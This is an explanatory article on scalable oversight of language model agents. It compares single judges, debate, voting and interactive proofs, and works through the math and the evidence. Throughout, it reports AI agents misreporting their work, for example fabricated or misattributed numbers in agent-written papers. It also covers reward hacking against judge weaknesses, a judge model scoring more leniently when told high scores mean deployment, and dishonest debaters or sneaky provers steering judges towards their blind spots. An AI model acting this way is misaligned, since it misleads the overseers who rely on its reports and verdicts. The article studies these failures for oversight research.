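# Debate and voting as scalable oversight protocols for language model agents

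## Overseeing an agent whose work is hard to check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) framed it as making better use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focused on systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer has far fewer resources and may be unable to reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

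The problem is most severe with agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps, often writing and running code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action when an agent takes a long series of them. Much of the oversight then happens after the work is finished, when a verifier (a person, a model or a panel) has to give a verdict on it.

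Debate and voting are two families of protocols for reaching a verdict on an agent's work. A protocol is a fixed set of rules for who contributes what and how those contributions determine the verdict. Both families remain research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

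### A study that the overseer cannot redo

Suppose a government department asks an agent whether immigration lowers public support for the welfare state. The agent analyzes international survey data and returns a report, its code and the code's output files. The report rests on twenty factual claims. One is that the main estimate comes from the model that compares each country with itself over time. Another is that dropping respondents with no recorded income leaves the result unchanged, and a third is that two earlier studies found the same effect. The study is sound if its data choices are defensible and all twenty claims are true.

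The official who must accept or reject the report has one afternoon, which is enough time to read it and properly check five of its 20 claims, but not nearly enough to redo the analysis. If exactly one claim is false and the official picks five at random, the chance of finding it is 25%.

The case adapts one from Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They point out that even an expert would struggle to judge such a project directly, because many decisions have several plausible answers and some requirements go unstated. For example, nobody thinks to tell the agent not to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one.

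Agents already do hard-to-check work cheaply. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including immigration and welfare. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The agents drew opposing conclusions from the same data, yet an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw roughly what a reader of a published paper sees, without the hundred specifications that each agent had tried before choosing one to report.

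An overseer who checks only an agent's estimates can miss a bias in its conclusions. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling one agent to pick the defensible analysis closest to the hypothesis raised its supportive conclusions from 2 of 20 runs to 18 of 20, while its estimates barely moved. Disagreement between agents also doesn't prove that one of them cheated. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested the same hypotheses on one stock-market dataset and disagreed much as human teams do.

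Plain errors are also common. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers to existing scientific work, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, the paper described work that the agent never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims from those papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run.

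### What the verdict is for

A verdict can serve as a training reward or as a decision about one piece of work. In training, the developer collects verdicts on many outputs and adjusts the model to make well-scored outputs more likely. When another model supplies the verdicts, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model for eight verdicts on each solution and used the share of approvals as the reward, so six approvals earned 0.75. When the verdict is a decision about one piece of work, the department uses the study or sends it back. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same distinction between a training method and a check on a model already in use.

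Wrongly accepting a study damages one decision, but a judge that wrongly rewards confident prose during training will produce a model that writes confident prose, and the error becomes more frequent as training goes on. This is reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Random mistakes by the judge mostly slow learning down, whereas the model can learn to exploit even a small systematic weakness. The direction of the error also matters. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

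*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets two targets for a decision to accept a claim: a maximum probability of accepting a false claim, however the model defends it (soundness), and a minimum probability of accepting a true claim that the model defends honestly (completeness). These targets conflict because the protocol rejects a claim that fails any check. Adding checks therefore lowers the chance of accepting a false claim but raises the chance of rejecting a true one. If an official wrongly fails a flawless study on 2% of checks, independently each time, the study passes five checks with probability 0.98⁵, about 90%, and twenty with probability 0.98²⁰, about 67%.

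### Four ways to reach a verdict

The simplest arrangement is a single trusted judge, either a person or a model, who reads the study and decides. Oversight then depends entirely on that judge's ability and good faith.

In debate, models argue opposing sides before a judge, who decides the winner. Their arguments are meant to narrow a question too large for the judge down to a point of disagreement that the judge can settle.

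In a voting protocol, several models or people judge the study separately, and the outcome depends on how many approve. Under a k-of-n rule, the study passes when at least k of the n voters approve. Majority and unanimity are special cases.

Decomposition splits the question into smaller ones until the verifier can judge each one directly, and then combines the answers. For the department's study, the obvious leaf questions are whether each of the twenty claims is correct and whether together they support the conclusion.

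Working systems combine ways of judging. Kenton and colleagues used a single model as the judge but averaged eight of its verdicts, while Lee and colleagues had one grading agent answer leaf questions that scientists had checked. Debate also comes in several forms. In the proposer-and-critic form, one model gives an answer and another assesses or attacks it. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed.

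Papers also use the word "debate" for multi-agent discussion, often published as "multi-agent debate", in which several models show each other their answers, revise them over a few rounds and commonly finish with a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge. Discussion has no judge, and nobody gains by exposing another participant's mistake. It is closer to voting after a conversation, so good results from it provide little evidence about whether a weak judge can referee two strong opponents.

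### Honest, competent, independent

A verifier is honest if it reports its real judgement, competent if it is right more often than chance, and independent if its errors are not correlated with those of other verifiers. A verifier can have one of these properties without having the others.

A reviewer who sees that claim 12 is false, but approves the study because the agent's maker is paying, is competent and dishonest. Dishonesty is harder to distinguish from incompetence in models. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave judge models identical texts and varied one sentence about the consequences of their verdicts. When that sentence said high scores would get the judged model deployed, one judge's rate of marking borderline-harmful answers unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The judge's ability had not changed, so something besides the text affected its verdicts.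 Its written reasoning never mentioned the sentence, and the experiment cannot establish whether the judge held one view and reported another.

A verifier can easily be honest without being competent. A script that searches the agent's files for each number in the report has no motive to mislead, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a test of this kind accepts 87–95% of misattributed numbers, since those numbers do appear in the files. A coin flip would accept only about half. Competence therefore has to be stated for a particular kind of case, because a verifier can be right about most claims and still wrong about nearly all the false ones that matter.

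Whether a group of reviewers is independent depends on how their errors are related. If three honest reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook and err on the same studies, the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer. Models seem to be closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that nine judge models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent voters.

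### Imitating a weak overseer

Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people oversee a system that surpasses every expert at everything, so researchers build the gap artificially.

One way to study this kind of oversight is to use a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems, and the trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In another experiment, they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its visible response to under fifty words. Among the pairs of debater and judge that Elasky and colleagues tested, the widest gap was on logic puzzles, where the debater solved 62.5% alone and the judge 12.5%. The weakness of this method is that the judge and the trained model have similar designs and training data,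 and Kenton and colleagues warn that a gap between people and superhuman AI may bring different kinds of failure.

Another way to make work hard to check is to hide information from the judge. The debaters read a long story, and the judge sees only what they quote. Debate can do well here just because the debaters find the relevant passage, and Elasky and colleagues note that its advantage shrinks once the judge can read the story too. The department's official, by contrast, has every file on the disk but no time to understand them. Limiting the judge's time or tools comes closer to that situation. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the agent but not to the judge.

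Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design by using exam questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the expert, who evaluates software requirements that a non-expert user and a model have written together.

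Sandwiching needs experts who can check the model's work, so it stops working where models outperform every available expert. Cotra bets that techniques that work for people at several levels of skill will keep working a little beyond the best of them. The dishonesty in oversight experiments is also usually artificial. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, like earlier debate experiments, depends on present models imitating a misaligned system reasonably well when told to argue for a false answer.

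### Measuring a verifier

In a hypothetical set of 100 studies, 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. One judge accepts all 100. Another accepts 60 of the sound studies and 4 of the flawed ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Selective | 76% | 20% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and the judge that does not evaluate the work scores highest on this measure. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed work that a judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound work that it rejects.

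Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes of work, so both classes count equally. For each class, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of members the judge labels correctly, FP the number of non-members it wrongly puts in the class, and FN the number of members it misses. The selective judge has an F1 of 120/144 = 0.83 on sound studies and 32/56 = 0.57 on flawed ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.70. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy would favour judges that default to one verdict.

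The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation to the truth) to 1. With a sound studies accepted, b sound rejected, c flawed accepted and d flawed rejected,

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)).

The selective judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (960 − 80)/1920 = 0.46. If a judge always gives the same verdict, the denominator is zero and the MCC is set to 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues track MCC during training and count a falling value as reward hacking.

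A raw approval rate is a poor guide to quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work. If only 20% of an agent's work is sound, that judge approves 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of it. The likelihood that an approval is correct also depends on how common bad work is. When 80 studies in 100 are sound, only 4 of the selective judge's 64 approvals are mistakes. With the same error rates on the 135 papers of Lee and colleagues, of which 21 passed the integrity check, the judge would accept about 16 good papers and 23 bad ones.

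Accuracy also misleads when the agent is mostly truthful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a mock protocol in which the judge believes whatever the agent argues. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which side to argue on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the mock protocol would have high accuracy while providing no oversight. The researchers propose measuring how much better an agent scores by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood.

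Performance gap recovered is a metric for the trained model. It is the model's improvement over a baseline divided by the improvement that a perfect reward would have brought. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the baseline reached 72.6% accuracy, debate training 74.7% and training on the true answers 77.3%. Debate training therefore recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 percentage points, or about 45%. The raw accuracies should be reported with this fraction because the gap is narrow, and 45% of it is only about two percentage points.

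## A single trusted judge

Debate, voting and decomposition all take more work than handing the department's study to a single trusted judge, so they are worth using only if they do better.

### What the judge has to go on

A single judge can answer the question independently and compare its answer with the agent's, which for the department would mean redoing the analysis. It can instead just read the agent's answer and decide whether it is correct. Or it can hear the agent defend the answer, and perhaps ask questions, while nobody argues the other side.

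In consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, a single model argues for one answer to the judge. Researchers usually tell this consultant to defend the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes it is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. If it is right on 75% of questions, a judge who always believes it also scores 75% without checking anything, which makes open consultancy much harder to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

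Relying on a single judge means assuming that the judge is honest, competent on the whole task, and free of systematic errors that the agent could learn to exploit. The department has to assume honesty because it has no second verdict to compare with the first. Gupta and colleagues showed that a model judge's verdicts can shift with the stated consequences without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Human judges are also under pressure. Recchia and colleagues mention institutional incentives that favour a positive outcome when someone has to decide whether a powerful model is aligned.

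### People who defer to the model

Bowman and colleagues reported that human judges who chatted with a model answered difficult questions better than either the humans or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues then reexamined the transcripts. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.52 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.60 for people who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing.

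If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. The evidence is only a correlation, and harder questions probably led to longer conversations anyway. But the correlation was absent for the long stories, which nobody had time to read, so prior knowledge was no use.

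This strategy can look like oversight while the model is weak. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions and would guess on the other 60, for an expected score of 70. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85, and the person has corrected 10 of the model's 25 mistakes. Now suppose a better model makes only five mistakes, all on questions the person can't answer. The pair scores 95, the same as the model alone, because the person corrects nothing.

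Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments on questions that few participants could answer unaided. In a preliminary study with 192 people, the model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could question it were right 69% of the time. People who first read model-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that these arguments did help when the model was wrong.

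In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that most but not all of GPT-4's answers were right; the actual share was 75%. Half of the freelancers also got GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, so both groups would have done about as well by always agreeing with GPT-4.

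Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it got wrong would help a non-expert find the right answer.

The judges were laypeople using very simple protocols, and Recchia and colleagues say that we can learn little about scalable oversight in general from their null results. Still, the department's official is in much the same position. The agent is usually right, and the official has one afternoon and a lot of material that appears to support the report.

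### Model judges with many rules to apply

A model judge can read everything, but it seems to become more lenient when it checks many requirements at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each judge checked every conversation against the whole set of rules and, in separate calls, against one rule at a time. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, both procedures should give the same verdict. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the set had two rules, rising to 40–80% with all 57.

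In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, as the judge, flagged this answer when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules. On their project page, Liao and colleagues describe another judge that passed an answer urging a tipsy passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver.

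When the judges had to write down a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list, so they could combine their own findings correctly. The difference between the two settings was in how they applied each rule. For 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the rate at which the judge found violations differed significantly between the settings, and the judge was nearly always more lenient with the full set.

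The experiment has no correct answers to compare against, so a conflict between verdicts doesn't show which one is wrong. Some of the growth in conflicts may come from false alarms in the one-at-a-time checks. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time, independently, would flag at least one rule in 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44% of flawless conversations after 57 checks. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be creative", where leniency may be sensible. However, the judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI gives the highest authority, including one on staying within an agreed scope of autonomy.

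Prompting didn't reliably reduce the inconsistency. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three of the judges more consistent and two less so. Liao and colleagues had more success training one judge to match its own single-rule verdicts, which cut its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. But this training would also teach the judge to repeat any false alarms in those verdicts. Rewriting the rules to include explicit priorities and exemptions resolved the conflict in about a fifth of conversations and created a new one in 4%.

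### Correcting a biased judge

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested model judges for twelve biases, including preferences based on an answer's length or position. It found that most judges had severe biases of many kinds, and that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model in early 2025, was highly susceptible to several. Newer judges may be less biased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes the frontier judges it tested as unbiased, but this finding is limited to those models and one prompt, and is based on small samples.

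An overseer can't simply subtract a judge's known preference, because a preference for long answers is a bias only if long answers are no better. On one dataset in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, longer answers ranked higher in the reference ranking. After correcting for length, the method recovered 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. The overseer needs some true labels to know whether a correction helps, and true labels are scarce when the work is hard to check.

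Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many true labels a judge can save. Suppose an overseer wants to know what share of an agent's answers are right. It has the judge's verdicts on a huge number of answers and true labels for a small random sample. It can average the verdicts, use the sample to estimate how far they are off, and subtract the difference. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the same as the MCC. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if the method treats the judge as a black box and gives an unbiased estimate, the judge can make the labelled sample worth at most

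1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its actual size. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half of the time, but no more often than the agent is right, then ρ² is at most 1/2. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed.

The saving is often smaller. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 64 right and 4 wrong, and rejects 16 right and 16 wrong. This gives ρ = 0.51 and a factor of 1.36, so the overseer needs about 735 labels instead of 1,000. The saving is small because the overseer has to use labels to find the judge's mistakes, and a judge no better than the agent makes at least as many mistakes as the agent does.

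Ranking agents by a judge's uncorrected verdicts can reverse their order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Agent A is right on those 80 and five more, and agent B is right on those 80 and 15 more. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, and B gets 85 because it shares five. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs on two-answer questions when the agents are right wherever the judge is. Using such scores as a training reward would push the agent towards the judge's mistakes.

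In their experiments, with models from 2024 and earlier, the possible saving from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B judged by giving probabilities instead, the saving also slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was only 5% less accurate than the judge. The theorem concerns average scores, so it can't be used to decide whether to accept one particular study. It also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. A more accurate judge can save more, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* finds the largest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the answers are right.

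*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's bias may not hold equally well for different models. An agent in training becomes a slightly different model at every step, so the overseer would probably have to keep collecting labels to keep the correction accurate.

### Training answers to be easy to check

One reply is to make judging easier than doing the task. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small verifier model learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A "helpful" prover earns reward for convincing the verifier with right solutions, and a "sneaky" prover for convincing it with wrong ones.

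*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, reports that the effects of the training carried over to people with limited time, who became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The game makes right answers clearer but also makes wrong ones more convincing, so an overseer benefits only if the deployed model behaves like the helpful prover.

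The model trained for clarity also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model to solve problems as well as it can and a separate translator to turn its solutions into a form that the verifier can check. At the game's equilibrium, the translator stays faithful to the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. But the verifier still learns from problems with known answers, so its skill would have to carry over to tasks without them.

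### Questioning one model as an interactive proof

Zhang and colleagues leave the model as it is and restrict what counts as evidence. A person questions one model over several rounds. Only checks that the person carries out count towards acceptance, and one failed check means rejection. The model's explanations can guide the next question but do not count as evidence.

Two bounds describe each check. The false-pass bound q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, whatever the model says. The execution bound c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

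1 − c(1 − q).

True claims also have a response bound a, the lowest probability that an honest model supplies what the check requires. A true claim passes a round with probability at least ac. Multiplying the per-round bounds gives bounds for the whole review.

Suppose the official draws one of the study's 20 claims at random in each round, and exactly one is false. A correct check misses the false claim with probability q = 0.95. With c = 0.98 and a = 0.99, the false study passes a round with probability at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.951. It takes 60 rounds to bring its chance of passing every round below 5%, since 0.951⁶⁰ = 0.049. Over 60 rounds, a sound study is guaranteed only a (0.99 × 0.98)⁶⁰, or 16%, chance of passing. Checking every claim once gives better bounds for both false and sound studies, but a sound study is still guaranteed only a 55% chance of passing.

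The method works much better when each check can expose an error anywhere in the work. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model multiplies two large matrices, A and B, and returns C. The person picks a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q = 0.5. Five such checks keep false acceptance below 5% and true acceptance above 90%. Four checks are too few to meet the first target, and six are too many to meet the second.

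| Review | Checks | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study: random claims, with repeats | 60 | 4.9% | 16% |
| Study: every claim once | 20 | 2% | 55% |
| Matrices: random vectors | 5 | 3.3% | 91% |
| Matrices: full recomputation | 1 | 6.2% | 94% |

Full recomputation misses the 5% target because Zhang and colleagues assume that a person gets such a long task wrong 6.2% of the time. If they halve the task's assumed difficulty, the single check meets both targets. Nobody has measured these rates in people, and the execution bound has to hold even when the model presents its evidence confusingly. Many judgements about a study, such as whether its data choices are defensible, also have no check with a known false-pass bound.

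Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a model takes the person's role and chooses its own questions, without any prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

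## Debate before a judge: the original game and what it assumes

A judge who questions a single model has to guess where its answer might be wrong. In a debate, a second model looks for mistakes and wins if it finds one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

### The rules

The simplest version has two debaters and a human judge.

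1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner should be whoever "said the most useful true thing". In their example, the debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. The debater for Alaska points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The debater for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. A judge who ended the debate as soon as they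 felt sure might miss a reply that would have changed their mind.

Two rules keep the debate on a single line of argument. First, debaters can't switch answers. A debater who proposed Alaska would lose by replying to "Bali" with "Hawaii", because that concedes that Bali beats Alaska. Second, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, whereas competitive human debaters lose marks for every point they leave unanswered.

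Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train models. Once a model has learned to debate well, its users can take its opening answer and skip the rest of the debate. The department would instead hold a debate to reach a decision about one finished study.

### One path through a tree of claims

Suppose a proposer says the immigration study is sound and a critic says it isn't. Each of the study's twenty claims rests on three supporting claims, and each of those rests on three facts that the official can look up. That makes 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 leaf questions, far too many for the official to check in an afternoon. The critic knows which one of the 180 facts is wrong.

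- The critic challenges the claim that dropping respondents with no recorded income leaves the result unchanged.
- The proposer supports it with three claims: the script drops all of those respondents, the new estimate is close to the old one, and the report quotes both estimates correctly.
- The critic challenges the claim that the script drops all of those respondents.
- The proposer offers three facts: the script drops everyone whose income field is blank, the survey leaves the field blank when income is missing, and the script ran to the end.
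- The critic challenges the fact about blank fields.

The official opens the survey's codebook and finds that it records a missing income as 99. The script therefore kept those respondents, and the critic wins. By settling one leaf question, the official has found an error that checking five claims at random would probably have missed.

A win for the proposer is weaker evidence than a win for the critic. The official can reject a study based on a fact they have seen, but to accept one they always have to rely on the critic to point out any false leaf it knows of. If the codebook had confirmed the fact about blank fields, the official would have verified one leaf, and their only evidence for the other 179 would have been that the critic didn't challenge them.

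### What a judge can settle in principle

Irving and colleagues explain the power of debate by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

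| What the judge gets | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One written proof x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A claim x and a reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate that can be longer for longer questions | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

NP contains problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding a factor of a huge number may be hard, but checking a proposed factor takes one division. In the holiday question, a list of Alaska's merits can't show that nowhere else is better, but a debate can if an opponent free to name any other place can't find a better one. With more rounds, debate can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, and complexity theorists believe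 it is much larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the proposer says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. It must say how many are below 8 and how many are from 8 to 15, and the two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. It says four and three, and the critic points to the range from 8 to 15, which contains only 11 and 13. The proposer divides its three primes into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the critic points to 12–15. The proposer then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. The critic points to 14–15, and the proposer has to say which number is prime. It picks 15, the judge divides by 3, and the proposer loses after four splits. Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 splits, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

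The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and it doesn't show that a person can be that judge.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They call this minimum the problem's debate query complexity.

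Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. It takes log₂(s) bits to name one gate among s. The judge reads those bits and then three more, for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂(s) + 3.

For a million gates, that is about 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

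The same method can shorten the judge's own work. If judging a debate takes a long calculation, the proposer writes the calculation out and the critic points to one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits, for an n-bit input, on exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each input length. If the answer depends on every input bit, every protocol needs at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing at random which bits to read lowers that minimum by at most three.

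The paper's conclusion mentions about 20 queries for a million-bit input, whatever the complexity of the problem, but this figure omits the constant in front of the logarithm. If the circuit that judges the debate grows as the cube of the input length, the bound is 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits, still a tiny fraction of the input.

But the number of bits is a poor measure of human effort. The judge in the proof compares three bits with a gate's truth table, whereas the official may need an hour to decide whether one data choice is defensible. The proposer also has to write out all million gates, though the judge reads almost none of them. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bound still holds when that power is limited and whether real language models come close to it. The result gives the department reason to hope that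 a longer analysis won't mean many more leaf questions, but it doesn't make those questions easier.

### What has to be true of the judge and the debaters

The judge has to be honest and right about the leaf question, because the whole verdict depends on it. High average accuracy isn't enough when a debater chooses the leaf. Suppose the official would misjudge 2% of the 180 leaves, or about four of them. That would rarely matter if the leaf were chosen at random. But a dishonest critic attacking a sound study only has to steer the debate to one of those four, and a critic trained against this official would probably learn which kinds of leaf to aim for.

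Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing or training better ones, or at least finding out which questions people can't judge. They also imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge can check by its logical form without understanding the terms. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and say only experiments can show whether people judge well enough.

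At least one debater must also gain by exposing a lie. The zero-sum rule provides this incentive, so neither debater has to be honest by disposition. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would require a separate measure of honesty, which nobody has, and both could earn the reward by telling the same consistent lie. This check can also weaken during training. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to point out lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a version that starts lying again.

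The two sides have to be about equally able, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Suppose the critic finds the false leaf in 90% of flawed studies and challenges a true leaf in the rest. If the official is right about 95% of leaves, the official rejects 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of flawed studies. With a weaker critic that finds the false leaf in only 30% of them, this falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32%. The official accepts 95% of sound studies in both cases, so you couldn't detect the weak critic from the results on sound studies. Irving and colleagues would match the debaters by using the same model for both. Speaking first or last may still be an advantage, which they would remove by holding each debate twice, once in each order.

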